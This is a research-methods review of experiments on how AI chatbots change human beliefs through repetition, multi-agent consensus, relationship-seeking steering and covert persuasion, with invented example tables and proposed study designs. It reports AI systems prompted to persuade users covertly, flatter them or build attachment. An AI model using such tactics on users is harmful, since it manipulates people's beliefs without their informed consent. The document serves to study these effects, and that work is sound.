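Many of the statements a chatbot might repeat are opinions rather than trivia with right answers. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023) reports three experiments, with 552 people in total, that used statements such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime."

In the first two experiments, participants classified each statement as a fact or an opinion when they first read it. Repetition made factual statements seem truer but had no detectable effect on opinions. In the third experiment, participants sorted the statements by topic instead, and repetition raised ratings of both opinions and facts by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Repetition therefore seems to affect opinions about as much as facts when people aren't thinking about the distinction, though the gains were small and the researchers did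 not randomly assign people between experiments.

Riesthuis and Woods also report that some opinions seemed less true after repetition if participants had correctly classified them as opinions. This comparison is uneven because the researchers removed misclassified statements from the repeated set but could not do so for the new set, which nobody had classified. The repeated set would have lost the opinions that sounded most like facts, and that alone could have lowered its average truth rating.

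In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested claims that people tend to reject. Americans who accepted climate science read a series of claims for eight seconds each and rated their truth after a 15-minute delay. In the larger experiment, with 110 participants, one earlier reading raised the average rating of skeptical claims from 3.18 to 3.78 on a six-point scale. Ratings of claims that agreed with climate science rose from 3.70 to 4.56, and the two increases did not differ reliably. Even among the 36 people most alarmed about climate change, ratings of skeptical claims rose from 2.97 to 3.50.

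The experiment used only four skeptical claims, and each person saw two of them twice, so the result may not generalize to other claims. Everyone also read both kinds of claims, so there was no comparison group to show whether repetition changed anyone's attitude to climate change. Studies of repetition often leave this question open. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that measured agreement instead of perceived truth, so their estimate doesn't show how much repetition changes support for a policy. Someone may come to believe that a congestion charge cuts traffic and still oppose it because of the cost.

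### Does knowledge protect people?

Repetition can make a false claim more believable even to people who know better, as with the kilt and the sari, but researchers disagree about whether this holds for very implausible claims. Hassan and Barber cite work by Fazio and colleagues in which repetition increased belief even in the claim that the earth is a perfect square. Riesthuis and Woods, citing work by Pennycook and colleagues, use the same claim as an example of a statement too implausible for repetition to make more believable.

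Part of the disagreement may come from the rating scale. If nearly everyone rates a statement "definitely false," a small increase in its plausibility may not lead anyone to choose the next point up. A study could then find no effect either because people resisted the claim or because the scale was too coarse to detect a change.

It also seems to matter whether people use their knowledge when they first see a claim. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which repetition had less effect on people who checked facts as they read, at least when they knew enough to check them. This fits the small effect among people who judged truth during exposure. Someone who knows their city's traffic figures might therefore still be influenced by a false claim they skim, but less by one they stop to dispute.

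### Separating belief from liking

Familiar statements might get higher ratings on any scale, so a higher truth rating does not necessarily mean that repetition affected belief in particular. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,000 British adults and 100 statements. Participants rated statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated some of them again on the same scale or a different one.

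When participants used a different scale each time, earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a typical statement by 0.26 points on a six-point scale. It had no reliable effect on ratings of interest (−0.03), sentiment (−0.04) or importance (−0.11). When participants rated truth both times, their truth ratings did not rise, which is consistent with the meta-analysis.

Repetition therefore doesn't seem to raise every kind of rating. But the sentiment scale, which ran from "very sad" to "very cheerful", described the statement's content. The experiment did not measure liking, which the mere-exposure effect changes. A reader may find a report of a flood very sad without disliking the report or the town.

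A chatbot study should therefore ask people how much they like the congestion charge, as well as how true, interesting and important the claims about it seem. It also needs a group that hears about the charge equally often without hearing the claim. The chatbot could tell that group where the charge would apply and when it would start. In this invented example, both ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Conversation | Truth of "the charge cuts traffic" | Liking for the charge |
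|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 50 | 40 |
| Mentions the charge six times without the claim | 50 | 43 |
| Says six times that the charge cuts traffic, without reasons | 58 | 43 |

Mentioning the charge raises liking by 3 points whether or not the chatbot makes the claim, as mere exposure predicts. The claim seems truer only when it is repeated, as illusory truth predicts. If liking had reached 46 in the last group, the further 3 points might have come from the belief that the charge cuts traffic.

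Liking and perceived truth may also respond differently to the number of repetitions. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking increased up to about 62 exposures. In their own experiment, most of the gain in perceived truth came within the first nine exposures.

### Why simulated participants cannot replace people

Griffin and colleagues also gave their task to GPT-3, an early large language model, 1,000 times for about $200. As with the human participants, repetition raised its truth ratings but not its other ratings. If language models in general responded this way, researchers could test the effects of repetition cheaply without recruiting participants.

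Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, found that it isn't. They had four small models play a social media user reading five news feeds that all included the same post. Each model then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings between repeated and new posts.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
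|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues consider Gemma the closest to people because its truth ratings rose most. But its importance and sentiment ratings also rose substantially, and those of the human participants in Griffin and colleagues' study did not.

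A larger model might match people better, but researchers would need human data to know which model to trust. Even a model that matches people on trivia might not match them in a conversation. Running a model many times isn't like testing many people. When Bouleimen and colleagues repeated a run with the same posts, the ratings were practically identical. The earlier posts were also still in the model's input when it rated them, so the experiment had no equivalent of a person forgetting over a month.

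### Crossing repetition with reasons

The conversation experiments by Argyle, Costello, Hackenburg, Lin and their colleagues did not vary how often the AI repeated a claim, so we can't tell from them how much repetition contributed to the attitude changes. Measuring its contribution requires an experiment that varies repetition and reasons independently.

Suppose researchers write five claims in favor of the congestion charge, such as "the charge cuts traffic" and "buses run faster once the charge begins." They test them beforehand to make sure that most people are unsure about them. For each participant, a computer randomly assigns one claim to each of five conditions:

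- The chatbot never mentions the claim, so it is new at the test.
- The chatbot makes the claim once, without a reason.
- The chatbot makes the claim six times, without a reason.
- The chatbot makes the claim once, with a good reason.
- The chatbot makes the claim six times and gives the good reason once.

The chatbot should give the reason only once, because repeating it would give people another chance to understand it. For claims without a reason, the chatbot can add a comment of the same length that doesn't support the claim, such as when the city council first discussed it. The chatbot can vary its wording, as it would in a normal conversation. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between exact repetition and paraphrase, though only 16 of their effects came from paraphrases.

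After the conversation, participants rate the truth of all five claims from 0 to 100. These invented averages show what different mechanisms predict.

| What is happening | New | Once, no reason | Six times, no reason | Once, with reason | Six times, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only illusory truth | 50 | 54 | 58 | 54 | 58 |
| Only reasons | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Both, independently | 50 | 54 | 58 | 64 | 68 |
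| Repetition makes people think more about the reason | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| Both, but frequent repetition seems pushy | 50 | 54 | 49 | 64 | 59 |
| Only mere exposure | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the two mechanisms work independently, a reason adds 10 points however often the claim appears. The first mention adds 4 points, and the next five add another 4 in total. Without the new claim for comparison, researchers would miss the effect of the first mention, which made up half of the total gain in Hassan and Barber's experiment.

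In the fourth row, repetition adds 6 points only when there is a reason. This gain is argument-driven, even though the researchers changed only the number of repetitions. Adding a condition with a weak reason would help confirm this, since the gain should disappear there. Mere exposure leaves all the truth ratings at 50, so researchers would have to measure how much people like the charge to detect it.

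A control group that has an unrelated conversation should rate the new claims too. A chatbot that convinces people the charge is a good idea may make every favorable claim about it seem truer, including claims the chatbot never mentioned. If new claims average 53 after the conversation about the charge and 50 after the unrelated one, the 3-point difference reflects a general change of opinion. Subtracting 50 instead of 53 from the ratings of the mentioned claims would overstate the effect of mentioning a claim by 3 points.

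This design shows which claims people believe but not what changed their support for the charge, because each person has only one overall level of support. To find that out, researchers need separate groups whose chatbots make the main claim once or six times, with or without reasons. They also need the control groups that discuss something unrelated or hear about the charge without the claim.

Comparing separate groups may require many more participants. Only five of the 366 effects in the meta-analysis came from experiments that gave repeated and new statements to different people. These five effects averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. Repetition may have less effect when everything a person rates is equally familiar. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37, researchers would need about 115 people per group, compared with about 540 for an effect of 0.17.

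Chatbot studies commonly ask for ratings before and after the conversation, which would cause problems here. If participants rate the five claims beforehand, none of the claims will be new at the test, and judging their truth may weaken the effect of repetition. Researchers can instead ask beforehand about general support for the charge and rely on random assignment to make the claims comparable.

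A second mistake is to compare people by how often the chatbot actually repeated a claim to them. A chatbot may repeat itself more to people who object, which could make repetition look ineffective. Comparisons based on usage logs have the same problem. Researchers should instead compare the conditions they assigned and use the transcripts to check whether the chatbot followed its instructions.

The effect of repetition is probably strongest right after the conversation. To find out how much of it lasts, researchers could write ten claims instead of five, test half of them right away, and save the other half for a test a month later. No claim should appear in both tests, since rating a claim is another exposure to it.

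## Test for social proof and emotional attachment

Repetition can make a claim more believable even when nobody in particular seems to hold it. Social proof and emotional attachment depend on the source: social proof on how many others appear to agree, and attachment on how the user feels about the AI. Researchers can vary both without changing the arguments, but few have. Experiments with several AI agents suggest that apparent agreement can shift opinions. Studies of attachment have mostly measured whether people want more contact with an AI rather than whether they adopt its views.

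### One voice or several

The simplest way to vary apparent agreement is to divide the same arguments among more speakers. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the participant's opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other. Their arguments were scripted, and either one agent gave all of them or several agents took turns giving the same ones. GPT-4 added only short replies, such as a summary of what the participant had said.

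When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points toward their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away from its side. Five agents did not do reliably better than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five unanimous opponents felt like a threat to people's freedom to choose, so some participants resisted. That is possible, but with about 30 people per group, the pattern could also be due to chance. Three agents were also more persuasive than one on the topic of video games, but the number of agents made no detectable difference on self-driving cars.

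Even when several agents give the same arguments as a single agent, some of the extra attitude change they produce could be argument-driven. People may listen more closely when a new speaker takes over, or lose interest when one agent gives every argument. Giving weak arguments to half of each group would test this, because closer attention should make weak arguments less persuasive from several speakers than from one.

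*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) varied which side AI agents took in a discussion. Each of the 127 participants discussed a factual question and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two supported the participant. In the last group, the two supporters switched sides in the third and fourth rounds. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them. On questions of values, the differences between groups were smaller and less consistent.

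Lee and Lee conclude that agreement among agents has an effect independent of content, but their design can't establish this. Participants who faced three opponents also heard three agents' worth of opposing arguments, while those who faced one opponent heard mostly supporting arguments.

### An agent that changes its mind

Someone's agreement may be more persuasive when people see them change their mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) recruited 480 people in Japan and assigned 120 to each of four groups. In every group, one agent spent five turns trying to persuade the participant to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. In three of the groups, it also tried to persuade a second agent called Yuu, who was skeptical at first and then either was persuaded in the third turn or stayed skeptical. Some participants had a five-turn icebreaker chat with Yuu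 beforehand.

Participants rated their eating habits before the conversation and their desired eating habits after it, both on five-point scales. The table compares each group's change with that of the group without Yuu, calculated from the differences Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Second agent | Change compared with no second agent | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, after an icebreaker | +0.27 | No |
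| Persuaded, no icebreaker | −0.16 | No |
| Never persuaded, after an icebreaker | −0.36 | Yes |

Neither group with a persuaded agent differed reliably from the group with no second agent, although the paper's title suggests that a persuaded agent helps persuade people. Persuaded Yuu looks effective mainly in comparison with unpersuaded Yuu. The experiment is therefore better evidence that seeing an unpersuaded agent weakens persuasion than that seeing a persuaded one strengthens it.

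The effect of the holdout may not be social proof either. GPT-4.1 wrote both agents' messages during the conversation, so the arguments differed between groups. An agent that keeps raising doubts about balanced meals gives the participant reasons to doubt them too. A fixed script would help, because Yuu could raise the same objections in every group and then say only "I'm convinced" or "I'm not convinced."

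Participants' acceptance of the persuasion also jumped in the third turn, when Yuu was persuaded. But they rated their acceptance after the conversation, while rereading it. They had also practiced judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, which may have made the experiment's purpose fairly obvious.

### Stated majorities

A chatbot can suggest on its own that other people agree, by citing a poll. In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used one prompt that told the AI to show that other people agreed, but a prompt like that can also change the rest of the conversation. A cleaner test would keep the arguments for the congestion charge fixed and add one sentence about a poll. Researchers could use real polls from different cities to show either a majority in favor or a majority against, without inventing results.

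A poll showing support among the participant's neighbors, who have never lived with a charge, is weaker evidence than one showing support in a city that has a charge, but disagreeing with neighbors may be more uncomfortable. Comparing the effects of the two polls would give a first indication of whether people treat a majority as information or as pressure.

### Learning from agreement or conforming to it

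Psychologists distinguish two reasons for following a group. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, describes them as informational conformity, where people assume others are more likely to be correct, and normative conformity, where they go along to gain acceptance or avoid social penalties. Both are exposure-driven, but informational conformity can be sensible, while normative conformity has little to do with whether the claim is true.

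How much a person should learn from agreement among advisers depends on whether the advisers are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a city's congestion charge cut traffic by more than 10%, and expects each adviser to be right 60% of the time. If one adviser says it did, the person should become 60% confident. If three independent advisers say so, confidence should rise to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 77%. With five, it should be about 88%. But five copies of one chatbot that always give the same answer provide no more evidence than one copy, so confidence should stay at 60%.

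A simple test is to tell some participants that the agents are copies of one model and others that different companies built them from different data. Both descriptions would have to be true. Learners should discount the copies, while people who conform may feel outnumbered either way. Some participants in Lee and Lee's experiment did think about independence, dismissing the agents that supported them as yes-men and taking the dissenter more seriously.

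Private answers and payments for accuracy can also help separate the two. The table shows what should happen to the effect of agreement.

| Change to the experiment | If people are learning | If people are conforming |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't see the participant's answer, and the participant knows this | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| Participants earn money for correct answers | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks |
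| The agents are copies of one model | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| Participants answer again alone, weeks later | Mostly remains | Mostly disappears |

Payments only work for questions with answers that researchers can check. Researchers can pay people for correctly estimating how much traffic fell in a city, but not for having the right opinion about whether their own city should have a charge. Privacy works for both kinds of question, but it doesn't remove all conformity. Someone who wants to belong to a group may come to believe what its members believe, and will then give the same answer in private.

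Song and colleagues tried to separate social pressure from informational influence by asking participants what had influenced them. When the agents disagreed with them, participants felt more pressure to agree with three or five agents (3.8 on a seven-point scale for both) than with one (2.9). When asked directly, one person in the single-agent group reported pressure, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One compared the agents to a high school clique. The number of agents had no reliable effect on ratings of informational influence. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement among AIs creates pressure without making an opinion seem more accurate, perhaps because people think of the agents as one system repeating itself.

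That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data support. One of the items meant to measure informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had given in to pressure could also answer yes. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate difference. Participants recorded their final opinions in a survey, not in front of the agents, so the shift was probably more than polite agreement. Everyone received the same payment whatever they answered, so the experiment didn't test accuracy incentives.

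*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a delay to separate lasting change from compliance. Its 124 participants answered a set of moral dilemmas alone, discussed 20 dilemmas a week later (two of the groups with an AI), and answered alone again two weeks after that. A changed answer that persists in the last session is unlikely to be an attempt to please the AI. It could still come from good arguments, repetition or a memory of the earlier answer, and the delay can't distinguish between these causes.

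### What a source label can rule out

Researchers can also keep the conversation the same and change only what participants believe about its source. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs...*, told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, though an AI wrote the messages in both cases. The conversations reduced belief by similar amounts in both groups.

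The effect seems to occur even when people don't think a machine is speaking, so it can't depend mainly on machines seeming neutral or free of motives. The AI label also doesn't appear to reduce persuasion much compared with a human expert.

Even if a message reduces belief equally when it is attributed to an AI and to a human expert, the source may still matter, because both labels may make it credible. Suppose the arguments alone would reduce belief by 6 points, and a credible source adds 4. If people trust the AI and the expert equally, belief falls by 10 points under both labels. The result would be the same if the arguments alone reduced belief by 10 points and the source added nothing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a third label with little credibility, such as "another participant with no special knowledge." If belief fell by only 6 points under that label, the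 credible sources were responsible for the other 4.

The third label should come with both strong and weak arguments, because people may check a doubtful source more carefully. If all the arguments were strong, this extra checking could hide the loss of credibility.

Labels may matter more in groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents worked toward a shared description over 40 rounds of paired communication. People were less willing to adopt a partner's expression when they judged the partner to be an AI, though this reluctance was weaker in groups with a high proportion of agents. But participants made these judgments themselves, so odd wording may have led them both to suspect an AI and to reject the expression.

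None of this tests attachment, because participants had no earlier relationship with the source. To test it, researchers could recruit people who already have an AI companion, write one message about the congestion charge, and randomly label it as coming from the person's own companion or from an unfamiliar AI. The arguments would be identical, so any difference in attitude change would come from the labeled source. Some of that difference might reflect trust in the companion's accuracy rather than attachment, so participants should also rate how well informed they think each source is.

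### Relationship-seeking in five doses

People who already use AI companions chose to do so, which makes them hard to compare with people who don't. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. Relationship-seeking included humor, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user.

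Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved normally, and at +1 it was at its warmest. They recruited 2,028 British adults, about 400 per dose, to talk with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

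The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not reliable) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
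| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

Both appeal and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5. Liking and wanting also diverged over time, as the relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness about the end of the week's conversations grew.

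At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Payment was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% did it. They rated their sadness about the conversations ending at 66 on average, compared with 36 among those who finished immediately, which suggests that the test measured something about attachment.

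Saying goodbye is a noisy measure of attachment, though. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm dose but also fairly common at the coldest one, so the positive and negative doses did not differ reliably on average. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of people who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

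The evidence for a rise in wanting AI companionship is clearer because it comes from comparing randomized groups and adjusting for what people wanted beforehand. The 95% interval for the rise is 3.2 to 8.5 points. In the single-conversation study, relationship-seeking had no reliable effect on this measure a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter.

### The attitudes that the trial measured

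Kirk and colleagues measured political and moral attitudes, but they are reserving those results for a separate paper. In the political conversations, the AI argued for a policy, and participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after. Each week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because the AI's level of relationship-seeking was assigned at random, these data should show whether a relationship-seeking AI changes opinions more than a cold one.

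The trial's results may not show why, because the trial did not vary the strength of the arguments and the steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. A more sycophantic model is more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In tests before the trial, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. An AI that gives in whenever a user objects might persuade less, even if the user likes it more.

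The change in beliefs about consciousness is the closest published result to an effect on users' views. But a model that describes its feelings and experiences is making claims about consciousness, so users may simply have believed those claims. The result doesn't show that they would have adopted the model's opinion on an unrelated subject, such as traffic.

### A month with ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

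| Topic of the conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% |

The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Daily contact alone doesn't explain these changes, since people who discussed non-personal topics had as many days of contact and hardly changed. This comparison helps control for mere exposure, because familiarity with ChatGPT should have grown in all three groups.

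The shift could reflect attachment, but people may also have learned that ChatGPT is good at discussing personal problems. Two shorter experiments in the same paper support the second possibility. After five minutes of sharing an emotional experience with an AI, people rated its emotional support higher than they had expected, whether or not they had wanted to talk to an AI. Wanting to repeat a conversation that went better than expected is a reasonable response to evidence. To identify attachment, researchers would have to show that people preferred their own AI to an unfamiliar one that was equally good.

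Shi and colleagues also relied on what people said they would do, not on whom they actually turned to.

### Wanting an AI and adopting its views

If a study finds only that people increasingly want to talk with an AI, it can't show that attachment is changing their values. Someone can look forward to talking with an AI every evening and still ignore its opinions on traffic. People also follow directions from navigation software they feel nothing for.

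In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot prompted to shift their judgments and others with a control chatbot. They rated the two as equally likable, but only the first changed their judgments, and its effect was larger two weeks later. Being likable was therefore not enough to change their views, but the study can't show whether the first chatbot would have been less persuasive if participants had disliked it. Costello and colleagues found that rapport did not predict belief change, but that rapport formed over a few minutes, so the finding doesn't show whether a much stronger bond formed over months would affect beliefs.

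The icebreaker result in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment suggests the opposite. When Yuu was persuaded, participants who had chatted with Yuu beforehand changed 0.43 points more than those who hadn't. Fondness for Yuu may explain the difference, but the icebreaker was about the participant's exercise, sleep or cleaning habits, so it could also have put people in the mood to improve their habits before the persuasion began. An icebreaker about an unrelated topic, such as films, would avoid this problem.

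*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest relevant experiment, in which a familiar assistant persuaded people little. The 3,160 American participants used a custom chatbot for four weeks, during which their average trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot at the end of the study.

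So a large shift doesn't require a familiar source. But this isn't a fair test of attachment, because the familiar assistant rarely made an argument about basic income. About 40% of the people in its group never saw it mention the topic, and most mentions were brief. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues also did not vary how warm the assistant was, and a user can trust a tool without being attached to it. A more informative test would have had the familiar assistant hold the open conversation with a random half of the participants.

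### Crossing attachment with argument strength

The missing experiment would randomly vary both the bond and the quality of the reasons. It could work as follows:

1. **Build the bond.** For four weeks, participants talk about personal topics with an AI steered to either +0.5 or −0.5. It never mentions the issues in the test.
2. **Present the case.** In the fifth week, participants read a message that gives strong reasons for a view, weak reasons for it, or information about something unrelated. The wording is the same for both AIs.
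3. **Vary the source.** Half the participants receive the message from their own AI, and the other half from an unfamiliar one.
4. **Measure attitudes.** Participants answer a private survey outside the app right after the message and again a month later.

A dose of +0.5 makes sense because attachment peaked there in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and −0.5 avoids the odd reactions to the coldest model. Four weeks seems a reasonable minimum. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked to a new chatbot once a week, and by the third week they had begun to see it more as they saw their own companions. People without a companion may need longer.

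Fixed messages avoid most of the sycophancy problem. If the steered models argued the case themselves, the warmer one might soften its claims or give way to objections, and the two groups would receive different arguments. However, reading a message is less like ordinary use than having a conversation. The warmer AI would also have flattered its users more during the first four weeks, so the experiment would test a bond based partly on flattery.

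Values are harder to change than an opinion about one policy. A value is a general standard that people apply to many issues, so the message could defend the principle that people should pay for the harm they cause others, with the congestion charge as its only example. The survey would then ask about the principle, the charge, and policies the AI never mentioned, such as a fee for noisy flights.

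These invented results show how many points each message might add to support for the principle, compared with the unrelated message from the same AI.

| | Strong reasons | Weak reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-avoiding AI | 5 | 2 |
| Relationship-seeking AI, if attachment makes no difference | 5 | 2 |
| Relationship-seeking AI, if attached users read more closely | 8 | 1 |
| Relationship-seeking AI, if attached users accept its view whatever the reasons | 8 | 5 |
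| Relationship-seeking AI, if attached users stop checking the reasons | 5 | 5 |

If attached users read more closely, the extra change from strong reasons is argument-driven. In the last two rows, weak reasons from a relationship-seeking AI add 5 points instead of 2, and the extra 3 points are exposure-driven.

To show that attachment changes values, a study would need to find that the extra effect of weak reasons appears when the message comes from the person's own AI and shrinks or disappears when it comes from an unfamiliar one. If the effect is just as large with an unfamiliar AI, four weeks with a warm AI may simply have made people more agreeable. The effect should also extend to policies the AI never mentioned and still be present a month later. A rise in sadness, goodbyes or plans for future companionship would confirm that the bond formed, but would not count as a change in values.

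The experiment would have to be large. If individual changes in support have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two weak-reasons groups requires about 700 people in each. The same chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two AIs in the gap between strong and weak reasons requires about 1,400 people in each of the four groups, or 5,600 altogether. Testing the unrelated messages and the unfamiliar source would require additional groups.

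Even a well-powered experiment could miss an effect that occurs in longer relationships with an AI. The warmer models in the trial raised sadness about the end of the week's conversations by only 6 points out of 100, so the two groups would differ modestly in attachment. If their attitudes changed equally, that would be good evidence about bonds formed in a month of short conversations, but weak evidence about people who have confided in the same companion for two years. A more realistic test for those users would present the same message under the name of either their own companion or an unfamiliar AI.

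## Check that each manipulation did what it was meant to do

Kirk and colleagues wanted their steering vector to make an AI seek a relationship with its user, but when they tested the model before the trial, they found that the vector also made it more sycophantic. This kind of test is called a manipulation check. It measures whether a treatment changed what the researchers wanted it to change, without changing anything else that matters.

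Experiments on AI persuasion need to check the text, to see whether the AI followed its prompt, and the participants, to see whether they noticed, remembered or felt what the researchers intended. One check can pass while the other fails. For example, a chatbot may present good evidence that a participant only skims, or a participant may be impressed by a case that contains no evidence.

### Counting claims and rating strategies

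The simplest way to check a text is to count something in it, such as the claims it makes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared GPT-4o's claim counts with those of professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.87. This shows that the two sets of counts tend to rise and fall together, but not that they are equal. If GPT-4o counted exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message, the correlation would be perfect.

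The researchers also chose the 198 messages so that their counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a sample of typical messages would. The experiments used 19 models, but all the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so counts could be less reliable for a model with a different writing style. Researchers who compare two versions of a chatbot should therefore have people count claims in messages from both, and report the average gap between human and model counts as well as the correlation.

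Text checks are especially useful when a treatment has no effect, because they can show whether it changed the text. For example, telling Llama to use fabricated information barely changed its share of false claims, and only the accuracy ratings revealed this.

A second model can also rate how heavily a message relies on each persuasion strategy. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for the AI's first message, and separately had other models extract and classify the factual claims in that message. The correlations between the number of specific factual claims in a message and its "facts and evidence" rating depend on which messages are compared.

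| Messages compared | Correlation of specific claims with the "facts and evidence" score | Correlation with the "sources and experts" score |
|---|---|---|
| All eight versions | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| All except No Facts | −0.19 | 0.39 |
| Baseline only | −0.30 | 0.37 |

The correlation in the top row is positive because No Facts messages were low on both measures. Within the baseline group, messages with more specific claims scored lower on facts and evidence. The two measures seem to capture different things. The strategy score reflects rebuttal, which includes citing contradicting evidence, offering alternative explanations and pointing out logical flaws. A message that rebuts a theory with one good point can therefore score higher than one that lists a dozen names and dates without rebutting anything.

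Researchers should therefore decide in advance which of these they mean by "facts." They should also test each measure on the comparison they plan to use it for. A score that separates messages written under two very different prompts may still be poor at ranking messages written under the same prompt, and the path model in the conspiracy study relied on that second comparison.

A text check should also look for unintended changes. Five of the eight versions in that study used the same system prompt and varied only what participants were told or how they rated their belief. These differences could still have affected GPT-4's arguments, for example if participants who expected a debate wrote more combatively. The strategy scores of these five versions didn't differ reliably, which suggests that the AI argued in much the same way in all of them, at least in its first message.

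### Checking that arguments match

Argyle and colleagues wanted their four treatments to present the same arguments in different ways. To check this, they converted everything the AI wrote to each participant into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They compressed each list to two numbers and plotted it as a point. Texts from the same treatment clustered together, so the treatments differed in presentation.

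They then had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence the core argument the AI made to each participant, and plotted the summaries in the same way. Apart from the expected split between liberal and conservative positions, the summaries from all four treatments overlapped. They concluded that the content of the arguments was largely the same.

This check is too coarse to show that the arguments were equally good. A comparison of ten cities over five years and a comparison of two weeks in one city could both be summarized as "congestion charges cut traffic." The check also can't distinguish treatments with arguments from the motivational interview, in which the AI offered no arguments of its own. The summaries for that treatment overlapped with those for the others, perhaps because the instruction asked GPT-4o for a core argument and it supplied one.

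A better check would remove greetings and formatting from the arguments and hide which treatment each came from. Raters would then list the distinct reasons and judge how well each supports the conclusion. Before seeing the results, the researchers would choose a difference small enough to ignore, such as half a point on a ten-point scale. The treatments match if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough to show a match, because with only a handful of ratings the difference would almost always be insignificant.

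### Why a prompt changes many features at once

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to be as brief as possible, without mentioning rapport, its rapport-building fell by 1.1 standard deviations and its factual rebuttal by only 0.35. Language models learn from human writing, in which brevity tends to go with fewer pleasantries and citations with an expert tone. An instruction to change one feature will probably also change the features that usually accompany it.

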